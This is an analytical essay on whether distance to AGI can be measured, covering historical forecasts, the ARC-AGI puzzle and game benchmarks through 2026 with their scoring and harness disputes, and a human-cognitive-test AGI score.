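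Another objection is that theory may not have to come first. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory, and engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained, in 1824, what limits their efficiency. People might likewise build an AGI without understanding it, by adjusting a very large model until it performs well enough. This counters Deutsch's claim about building AGI, but not his claim about measuring progress towards it. Mine owners could compare two engines by the coal they burned, but without Carnot's theory they couldn't tell how far either engine was from the best one possible.

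Deutsch accepts that a result could show AGI had arrived. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would convince him. He still denied that anyone can test for AGI the way they test software, because human thinking consists mainly of choosing one's own motivations. The systems that proved famous mathematical conjectures in 2026 would not qualify, since people chose the problems.

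### Trees, rockets and chess

The monkey in Stuart Dreyfus's analogy does get closer to the moon by climbing a tree. At the top of a twenty-metre tree, it has covered about five millionths of one per cent of the distance. Calling this progress towards reaching the moon is absurd because everyone knows that trees stop and that nobody can climb through empty space. In AI, people disagree about whether today's methods have a similar limit or could be developed into AGI, as early rockets were developed into ones that reached the moon. The analogy therefore works only for someone who already believes that today's methods will stop short.

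Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI pioneer at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply to Hubert Dreyfus's claim that AI was stagnating after early successes. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) asked "How is progress measured?" and complained that Dreyfus had not even tried to say. He argued that Dreyfus looked only at finished programs, so he was bound to see stagnation when researchers moved from quick demonstrations to basic problems. Papert compared this to aviation, where the first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, but the people solving the problems of supersonic airliners in the 1960s could do neither.

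Papert also objected to treating whether computers can play chess as a yes-or-no question. Some computers could play to some degree, so answering sensibly meant at least ranking computers and levels of play. He thought it reckless to draw conclusions about all possible computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, when nobody had tried one with a million times the capacity. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus himself while one of his papers was in press.

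Papert was right about chess and about the size of computers, but a scale of chess strength measures only chess strength. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it used methods that were of little use for anything else. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew on this to argue that because people don't know in advance how much intelligence a task takes, the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A surprising success is therefore partly evidence that the task needed less intelligence than people thought. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the chance of a pass without general ability was higher than they had assumed.

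Yudkowsky read the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go differently, because its methods looked more general. That seems the right way to treat the first-step fallacy. Not every improvement is progress towards AGI, but some may be, and how a system achieved a result affects how much evidence of progress the result provides.

Hubert Dreyfus's reason for pessimism also applied to a particular kind of AI. He thought that researchers in the 1960s were bound to fail because they tried to write down the mind's rules and representations explicitly. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished this logic-based school from a rival one that used statistics and was inspired by neuroscience. Today's language models descend from the rival school. They may also have some fatal limit, but critics would have to identify it separately.

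### Borrowing a distance from another technology

People who can't measure the distance to AGI often estimate it by comparison with a technology whose history is better known. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, makes the comparison with fusion. In its account, physicists fully understand the laws behind fusion, scientists agree that an existing blueprint will work, and a worldwide consortium has tens of billions of dollars to build it. AGI has no agreed theory and no blueprint that most experts believe in, and its largest projects cost tens of millions, which people often call too expensive. Most readers given these descriptions without the names would expect fusion first, so the post concludes that AGI is no closer. It gives fusion less than even odds of "positive energy" by 2035.

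One commenter pointed out that experts kept finding fusion harder than they had expected and AI easier, although another recalled that people had been overoptimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage. A third said that the funding gap reflected politics and that ITER's cost should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips. The comments also mentioned the railway network that Hitler planned across Europe during the Second World War, with rails three metres apart. It required no new science but was never built, whereas people have since landed on the moon and made smartphones.

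The contrast in funding has since disappeared, as individual AI companies now spend billions. A bigger problem is that the lack of a theory makes the distance to AGI unknown, not necessarily large. Yet the post concludes from this that AGI is "at least as far away", which is a claim about distance.

The rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine made the opposite mistake. Stine (1961), in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, plotted the top speed of travel from walking, at 4 miles an hour, through horses (30), ships (40) and trains (128) to aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound. The curve bent upwards even on graph paper that turns exponential growth into a straight line. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but a curve such as

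v = C / (t₀ − t)

does, at the date t₀. Stine read that date off his graph and announced that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". People who retell the story usually say that he predicted travel faster than light. The curve implies it, though he didn't put it that way.

According to Stine, US Air Force officers had drawn the same curve in 1953 and concluded that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik did so that October. But in 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the moon at nearly 25,000 miles an hour, about 1/27,000 of the speed of light, and astronauts have hardly improved on that since.

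The science writer Damien Broderick (1997), in an extract from his book *The Spike*, called the curves "totally bogus" because they joined four or five unrelated histories. Stine had himself noticed that the curve for every kind of vehicle levels off and rises again only when a new kind appears. His forecast therefore assumed that a new kind would always be invented in time. It also required an absurd amount of energy, and he used another curve to forecast that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun generates. The novelist Robert Heinlein was more careful. According to Black Gate, he also drew a steepening curve of human achievement, in 1952, but he listed faster-than-light travel among the things that would not come by 2000.

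Heinlein knew from relativity where the speed curve had to stop. No known law sets a similar limit on AI performance, and human beings show that physics allows at least their own level of intelligence. Stine's failure is therefore a warning about extrapolation, but it doesn't show that the trend in AI will break. Sullivan (1996), in *Prediction*, also credits Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power, so the same article contains a failed extrapolation that sceptics can cite and a successful one that optimists can cite.

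Yudkowsky's favourite examples are of people who thought success was far away when it wasn't. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in December 1942 he produced one. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't see how to do something feel much the same whether success is fifty years away or two.

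Both stories are roughly true, but both rest on later recollections. Wright's remark comes from a 1908 speech in which he recalled his mood after a disappointing season with gliders. In another account, he said a thousand years. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled the conversation in which Fermi gave his figure. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when his colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, put the chance at ten per cent. Nobody had yet established whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Within weeks, experiments suggested that it does.

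The Wrights and Fermi both went from a bad guess to a usable measurement well before they succeeded. The Wrights built a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901, found that the published figures for lift were unreliable, and were soon calculating how much engine power they would need. Fermi's team built test piles of uranium and graphite and measured k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction sustains itself once k reaches 1. In 1941 they got 0.87, so they were 0.13 short, and they knew that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise the figure.

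The two cases suggest that the distance to a new technology becomes measurable when somebody learns what the technology requires. They don't show that the distance stays hidden until the end. Yudkowsky grants that Fermi could see success coming in the last months. His point that outsiders could not is fair, especially for a secret wartime project.

He also chose only examples that ended in success. Mitchell lists failed predictions from AI's own history. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1961 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. A forecast based on history would need a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, and people would still disagree about which of them resemble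 AGI.

### Who has to prove what

Effective altruists, who try to direct charitable money to where it does the most good, have argued over who bears the burden of proof. In one exchange, an AI researcher argued that current technology is irrelevant to superintelligence, that predicting superintelligence within a decade is an extraordinary claim, and that its proponents must prove it. An opponent agreed that AGI would probably not come that soon but objected to treating the chance as negligible. The opponent reasoned that if there is a 25% chance of AGI in the next hundred years, spreading it evenly gives 2.5% per decade, and thought that even a fifth of that, 0.5%, was worth worrying about given the stakes.

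The opponent conceded that the 25% might be far too high, and that there was little evidence that AGI was fewer than twenty more jumps away, each the size of recent ones. The researcher took this as conceding the point. But nobody in the exchange had good evidence that AGI was twenty jumps away either, and calling it far away is as much a claim about distance as calling it near. A sceptic who thinks the distance can't be measured can decline to make either claim, but can't then use the lack of a measurement as grounds for a very low probability.

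Another participant objected that a claim such as "2% within ten years" is unfalsifiable. If the ten years pass without AGI, someone who said 2% and someone who said 60% can both claim they were right. This is true of a single forecast. A forecaster's record on many other questions can show whether their probabilities deserve trust, but it is weak evidence about their forecast of an event unlike any of those.

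A forecast doesn't always require measurable progress. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 at the start and still 20 after any number of failures. In general, if each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the expected number of further attempts is 1/p. Failed attempts bring success no closer, but anyone who knows p can make a sound forecast. If AGI needs one unpredictable idea, as Deutsch suspects, research may be like this. If it needs a long series of ordinary improvements, progress accumulates and a test could in principle track it. Nobody knows which description fits AI research, or what p would be if the first one does.

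### What the results of 2025 and 2026 change

Recent results most weaken the premise that success at one task is no evidence of ability at others. That was a fair description of Deep Blue, but a single general-purpose model now writes software and proves theorems, and GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of most of ARC Prize's interactive puzzles without instructions. A critic can still say that training data covers more of these tasks than it appears to, but that is a claim about particular tests, which researchers can check.

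Critics since Dreyfus have kept pointing to common sense, which Mitchell describes as the "unexpected obstacle", but it is no longer such a safe example either. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. Language models passed 90% by the end of 2019. Few people concluded that machines now had common sense, so the episode also shows how hard it is to name a test in advance and then accept its result.

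Doubt about whether AGI is possible has also weakened, at least for definitions based on performance. Machines have passed human level at so many tasks that a barrier below that level is harder to believe in.

The missing theory has still not been found. Nobody can say, for example, whether fixing GPT-5's failure to store new long-term memories will take one idea or twenty. Deutsch can dismiss all the new results, as he dismissed the chatbots of 2012, but then almost nothing short of a GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity could show him to be wrong.

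Better results also don't settle what the goal is. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggested in June 2026 that this need not matter for a while. He compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. "The Bay Area" is vague, but a driver who is far away can still tell which way to go, and the vagueness causes trouble only near the end. San Francisco and San Jose are about 42 miles apart. From New York, their directions differ by about one degree, but from midway between them, they are in opposite directions.

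Irving's comparison is a good answer to Hanna and Bender for early progress. When language models went from garbled sentences to useful answers, they moved towards nearly every definition of AGI at once. But he assumes that the differences between definitions are small compared with the distance left, and experts have given dates 69 years apart for two targets that sound alike. He also assumes that the current route leads all the way to AGI, which steady progress doesn't guarantee. A driver leaving New York for Honolulu would make steady progress for days, in almost the same direction as one bound for San Francisco, before reaching the sea.

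If AGI is as near as Brockman says, different definitions of it should by now require different kinds of progress. A company that trains its models on more and more occupations could then truthfully say it was getting closer to AGI as OpenAI defines it, while making little progress towards AGI as Chollet defines it.

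## The ARC-AGI puzzles, 2019 to 2026

Chollet built a test for his own definition of AGI, and seven years of scores now show how it has held up. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he gave a formula for intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills. In simplified form, and among systems that reach the required skill, it averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

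Priors are the information a system has about a task before it starts, experience is the information it gains after that, and generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond both. If one person reaches a given standard of chess after a hundred games and another needs ten thousand, the first has the higher ratio. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet views an AGI as a system that can efficiently learn skills and solve problems it was not designed or trained for.

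Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly, because Chollet defined its terms by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. But it does determine how a test should be designed. If testers don't know how much a system has practised, they can't tell whether it learns fast or has just practised a lot. The tasks therefore have to be new to everyone who takes the test, and solving them should require only knowledge that everyone already has.

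Each of Chollet's puzzles consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and a further grid without a partner. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to the last grid. In a typical puzzle, the first grids might contain loops of green cells, and the second grids the same loops filled in yellow. The last grid has loops of different shapes, one of them with a gap, and the solver must see that a loop with a gap has no inside to fill. Every cell of the answer must be right, and the solver gets two attempts. The grids are at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, which language models receive as digits. The puzzles assume only what most children know by the age of four, such as that objects persist, what "inside" means and how to count.

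### ARC-AGI-1 and what the scores meant

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first contest, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Its program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The program was not considered generally intelligent, but language models did worse for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, as Chollet noted in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

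Those four years were good evidence for Chollet's account. Developers made language models much larger and trained them on far more text, and the models improved at almost everything else. If the models mostly retrieved patterns from their training data, as Chollet thought, greater size and more text would help little with puzzles whose rules were new. Progress came instead from methods that let a system adapt during the test. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using the examples in each puzzle before it answers.

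In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 18% in ARC Prize's tests months earlier. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but he also reported that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. This broke no rule, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles so that people can learn the format. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the training had contributed to the score.

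o3 was also more expensive than people. It cost about $26 per puzzle when it scored 75.7% and $4,560 when it scored 87.5%, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Under a definition of intelligence based on efficiency, this should count against o3, though computing costs usually fall fast, unlike the cost of human labour.

Whether o3 had reached human level depends on which humans it is compared with. Two people picked by ARC Prize had scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, but nothing suggests that they were typical. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. On that set, o3 scored 82.8% and 91.5%. So o3 did much better than the average crowd-worker but worse than the two people ARC Prize picked, and it failed some puzzles that most people find easy.

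Some computer scientists doubted that the puzzles measured anything general. "There's nothing about ARC that's general," Ben Recht said in the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. José Hernández-Orallo thought the puzzles might mainly test how well a model recognises images, since earlier language models could solve similar problems when someone described the grids in words.

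The best support for Recht comes from very small programs. CompressARC is a network with 76,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in large language models. It starts each puzzle untrained and learns only from that puzzle's examples, yet it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. This is impressive by Chollet's ratio, which divides by experience, because the network has almost none. But his definition averages over a range of tasks, and CompressARC does well only because the range here is one family of puzzles. It can't write a letter or play draughts. A high score is evidence of general learning only if the system wasn't built for the puzzles. In 2024, a group of cheap contest programs that were built for them could together score 81%.

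### ARC-AGI-2 and the colour code

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept the format but used rules with several steps, so people took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30. At least two people from the general public solved each puzzle. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the 2026 results, released on 4 December, a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles and three other teams passed 85%. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same score. Contest systems have to run without internet access on limited hardware, so Chen could not have passed the puzzles to a company's largest model.

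Between those two contests, ARC Prize found a sign that its puzzles were no longer new to the models. It had given Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits, with a prompt that did not mention ARC-AGI or say that the digits stood for colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those digits in ARC-AGI.

The code has been public since 2019, so the model may have picked it up from web pages about the test. Its familiarity with the code shows that it recognised the kind of puzzle, but not that it had the answers, and nothing suggests that the hidden puzzles had leaked. Chollet's test depends on the experience term in his ratio being small, and the size of that term for Gemini 3 was unknown.

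ARC Prize also described how a developer could train a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing any of them. The model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has practised on. ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose, but says it can't tell how much it raised their scores. The winners of the 2025 contest openly used large numbers of artificial puzzles.

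A program with no neural network can also score points on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger describe one in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that scores 13.33% on the public puzzles, at a cost of a small fraction of a cent each. The third-placed team of 2025 scored 12.64% on the hidden puzzles. Case and Danger see their result as a sign that old-fashioned symbolic reasoning is underrated, and they may be right. The result also means that a score in the teens is weak evidence about general ability.

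### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

In March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by exploring, then plan how to win. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty and contains no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To make winning by luck unlikely, the designers rejected any level that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries, except for some introductory levels.

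They also tried to fix the weakness that Gemini 3 had exposed. Only 25 of the games are public, and the 110 hidden ones are harder and work differently, so practising on the public games should help less.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. It calls these games "100% solvable by humans", though most people may fail some of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for the public games, which are the easier ones. All ten players finished one game, but only two of fourteen finished another. Altogether, players solved the game in 145 of the 342 recorded plays, or 42%.

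The score depends on how many actions a system takes, since ARC Prize treats actions as a measure of how much experience the system needed. Let h be the number of actions the median human took on a level, counting only people who completed it, and a the number the system took. The score for the level is

S = (h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. A level the system does not complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the score is

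(S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) / 15,

and it can't exceed the share that the completed levels have of the total weight.

Suppose the human figures are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. A system takes 10, 25, 60 and 80 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is (1 + 1.28 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or 27%, even though it finished four of the five levels and took at most twice as many actions as the median player on each of those four. Without the squaring, the same play would score 41%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise wasteful play, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from any theory of learning, so a score of 27% can't mean that a system is 27% of the way to human ability.

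The human baseline has also changed. ARC Prize first compared systems with the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median player in April 2026 because one lucky run could set the standard. The new baseline is still demanding because it excludes everyone who got stuck. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games and reported that one of its models scored 38.3%. The model's score was therefore about 80% of the average tester's and 38% of ARC Prize's baseline.

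### Why the first scores were so low

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.5%. The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. ARC Prize published its human data in April and presented it as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI."

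Scores also depended on how the test was run. In July, OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of simple games. It found that ARC Prize's test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

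ARC Prize had seen a similar effect before the launch but drew a different conclusion. On one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize took this as proof that specially built harnesses don't help on unfamiliar games, and it excluded them from its official leaderboard. That rule was sensible for harnesses whose designers had studied the games, but OpenAI's settings contained no knowledge of the games and were available to any customer. Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply, which The Decoder carried in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and said that general settings were fair if testers clearly reported them and the cost.

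A low score is good evidence that a system lacks an ability only if a system with that ability would have scored higher. The official harness made this doubtful because it limited the models' memory. That limit probably accounted for some of the gap between 0.5% and human play in March, but nobody knows how much, because ARC Prize did not also run the March models without it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and some people immediately called it AGI. ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness and the provider's adapter. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the adapter kept its reasoning and compressed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on 55 hidden games and the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars. "Reasoning effort" is a setting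 for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

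The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of six runs, but the worst still reached 96.7%. Reasoning effort made a large difference without the adapter and almost none with it. A likely explanation is that in the standard harness the model spent much of its extra thinking reconstructing what it had already worked out. That doesn't easily account for why "none" beat "low" by a wide margin, and ARC Prize offers no explanation.

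Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two figures come from different harnesses. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledged making this mistake in its own coverage and gave the proper comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise between two models from the same company. There is no matching adapter figure for Sol, whose 38.3% comes from the easier public games.

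TNW argues that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, the model with a memory system attached, while OpenAI sells a model. This seems too strict. The adapter uses documented features that any developer can turn on, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already retain reasoning and compress old material, so their users have something closer to the 99.9% system than to the 62.7% one. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, so its 37 extra points don't come from a designer's knowledge of the test. The higher figure is the better measure of whether AI can learn unfamiliar games of this kind.

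The standard harness is better for the narrower purpose of comparing models from different companies on equal terms, though the ranking still partly reflects how well each model writes notes to itself. By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. With their own companies' adapters, they scored 100% and 97.5%, which narrowed the gap from 20.5 percentage points to 2.5.

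ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. The reason isn't obvious, since the human testers didn't have to play from notes.

Contest entries show how much a memory system can help a weaker model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent on an open model and compressed the model to run on a single graphics card. Throughout a game, the agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and useful code. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison with Astra. Frieder also designed the agent for these games, so the score partly measures Frieder's own ingenuity.

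### The prediction that failed

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI systems. It thought that even an AI that solved a game would probably need far more exploration than a person. The prediction was useful because it followed from Chollet's account of what language models lacked and because a result could contradict it.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reports that leading models now either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do.

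On ARC Prize's own measure, Astra learns these games faster than people do, and anyone who accepted the measure in March should count that as progress towards AGI as Chollet defines it. Another reading is that actions are a poor measure of learning. ARC Prize doesn't count anything a system does in its own reasoning, so a model can consider a hundred moves and have only the one it makes counted. The measure also leaves out what a system learned in training. People have a lifetime of experience before they play, and Astra has been trained on a large part of everything people have written, presumably including a great deal about video games. Chollet's ratio puts all relevant experience in the denominator, but h/a includes only the experience gained inside the game.

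The second reading has some merit, but ARC Prize knew about both omissions when it chose the measure and would surely have counted poor action efficiency against the machines. It would be unfair to treat the omissions as a flaw only after the machines had won. People are still cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

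Other tests give reason for caution about how general the gain was. TNW reports that Astra scored no higher than the model it replaced on an index of many benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. If a large rise in general learning ability caused the leap on ARC-AGI-3, one would expect higher scores on other tests too. Those tests may reward knowledge more than learning. But when scores rise sharply on only one test, that test is usually measuring something narrower than its name suggests.

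### A gap that moves

ARC Prize says its series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". Whenever AI masters one version, ARC Prize looks for new tasks that people can do and AI can't. In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with any more tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

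This gives the series a clear end point, which most claims about closeness lack, but no way to measure the distance to it. Each version starts with scores near zero because its designers chose tasks that AI failed. The versions share no common scale, so a drop from 87.5% on one to under 1% on another fifteen months later doesn't show whether AI got better or worse. Scores within a version show change, but to measure closeness, ARC Prize would need to know how many more versions there will be.

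Something about the gap can be learned from the tasks themselves, though.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes for a whole game |
| Time until a system passed 75% | 5 years | 21 months at most | 6 months, with the adapter |

The designers have had to choose tasks that take people longer in order to find ones that AI fails. Judging by the 42% success rate on the public games, they have also had to accept tasks that fewer people can do. ARC Prize would presumably have used thirty-second puzzles that stump the best models if anyone could still write them. So the set of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI seems to be shrinking, at least among puzzles and games on a screen. Each version has also lasted less time than the one before, but this is weaker evidence,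 because companies paid far more attention to the later versions and spent more on them.

In April 2025, the best models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2. In a debate among effective altruists that month, a sceptic who expected no AGI by 2030 said that a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI, and that several years without one would show slow progress or none. The sceptic added that even a score of 100% would not show that a system was AGI. An opponent replied that low scores meant little because the designers had picked tasks that were hard for AI, and another thought that models might suddenly master the puzzles within one or two model generations.

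The sceptic's statement is worth more than most interpretations of benchmarks because it was made about twenty months before Chen's 91.25%, so it couldn't have been fitted to that result. By the sceptic's own standard, the score counts as progress. But the sceptic had also argued that a model which needs special training for the puzzles shows that it can't generalise, and systems built for the contest are open to that objection. The sceptic didn't specify what kind of system had to get the score, or how much progress it would show.

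ARC Prize also said in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it kept to this in September. It argues that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended. It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". Failure can prove that AGI hasn't arrived even though success can't prove that it has, because a system that can't learn a simple game lacks something that people have, but one that can may still lack a great deal. For example, ARC-AGI-3 lets each player try a game only once, so it doesn't test whether a system remembers next week what it learned today.

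According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for an "invention gap", with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely have such ideas, and few can produce one during a ninety-minute test. If ordinary people also find the tasks hard, a low score for AI will no longer be evidence of the residual gap that Chollet described. It could still show that AI falls short of human inventors, but they are a small minority of people, so a system might pass Chollet's test for AGI while failing ARC-AGI-4.

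## AGI as a percentage: scores built from human cognitive tests

ARC Prize's puzzles and games mainly test how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar, so they leave out much of what people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to cover the rest, starting from a list of mental abilities that psychologists had compiled by testing people.

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. For over a century, researchers have given people batteries of tests and checked which scores rise and fall together. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, usually reads well too. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to explain such patterns by a smaller number of underlying abilities. CHC theory arranges these abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80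 narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major IQ tests now follow this theory.

One standard version, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and built their ten domains from the rest. Their co-authors include McGrew and Brockman's critic Gary Marcus.

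### How the score works

Each domain is worth ten points, and the total out of 100 is the "AGI score".

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in school science exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
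| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List round objects for a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a cube to its unfolded net | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond at once to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

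Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities, many of which have a pass mark. A model that scores more than 95% on the GSM8K word problems, for instance, earns both points for arithmetic, provided it hasn't memorised the answers. To test memory storage, the tester has to start a new session and turn off search tools, so that the model can't reread or look up what it was told. Anyone can grade a model by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

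Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Four points depend on Raven's matrices, a pattern test often used to measure intelligence, and a system gets all four only if it reaches the 90th percentile of people on both a picture version and a verbal one. About nine in ten people would lose points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% means mastering everything tested, which is more than having a college degree. An ordinary graduate would presumably also score below 100%, and without knowing that score, one can't tell how far GPT-5, which is 43 points short of 100%, is from such a person.

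Pass marks can also hide progress. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott report results on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. The pass mark on SPACE is 80%, so GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning. A zero can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability entirely or that it just missed the pass mark.

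In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's web page. GPT-6 Astra has no official AGI score, so the measure can't yet show whether 2026 models have improved on long-term memory.

### What adding the domains assumes

Adding up the points lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading", since a model could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside it. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits it, which fits oddly with a score that adds the parts together.

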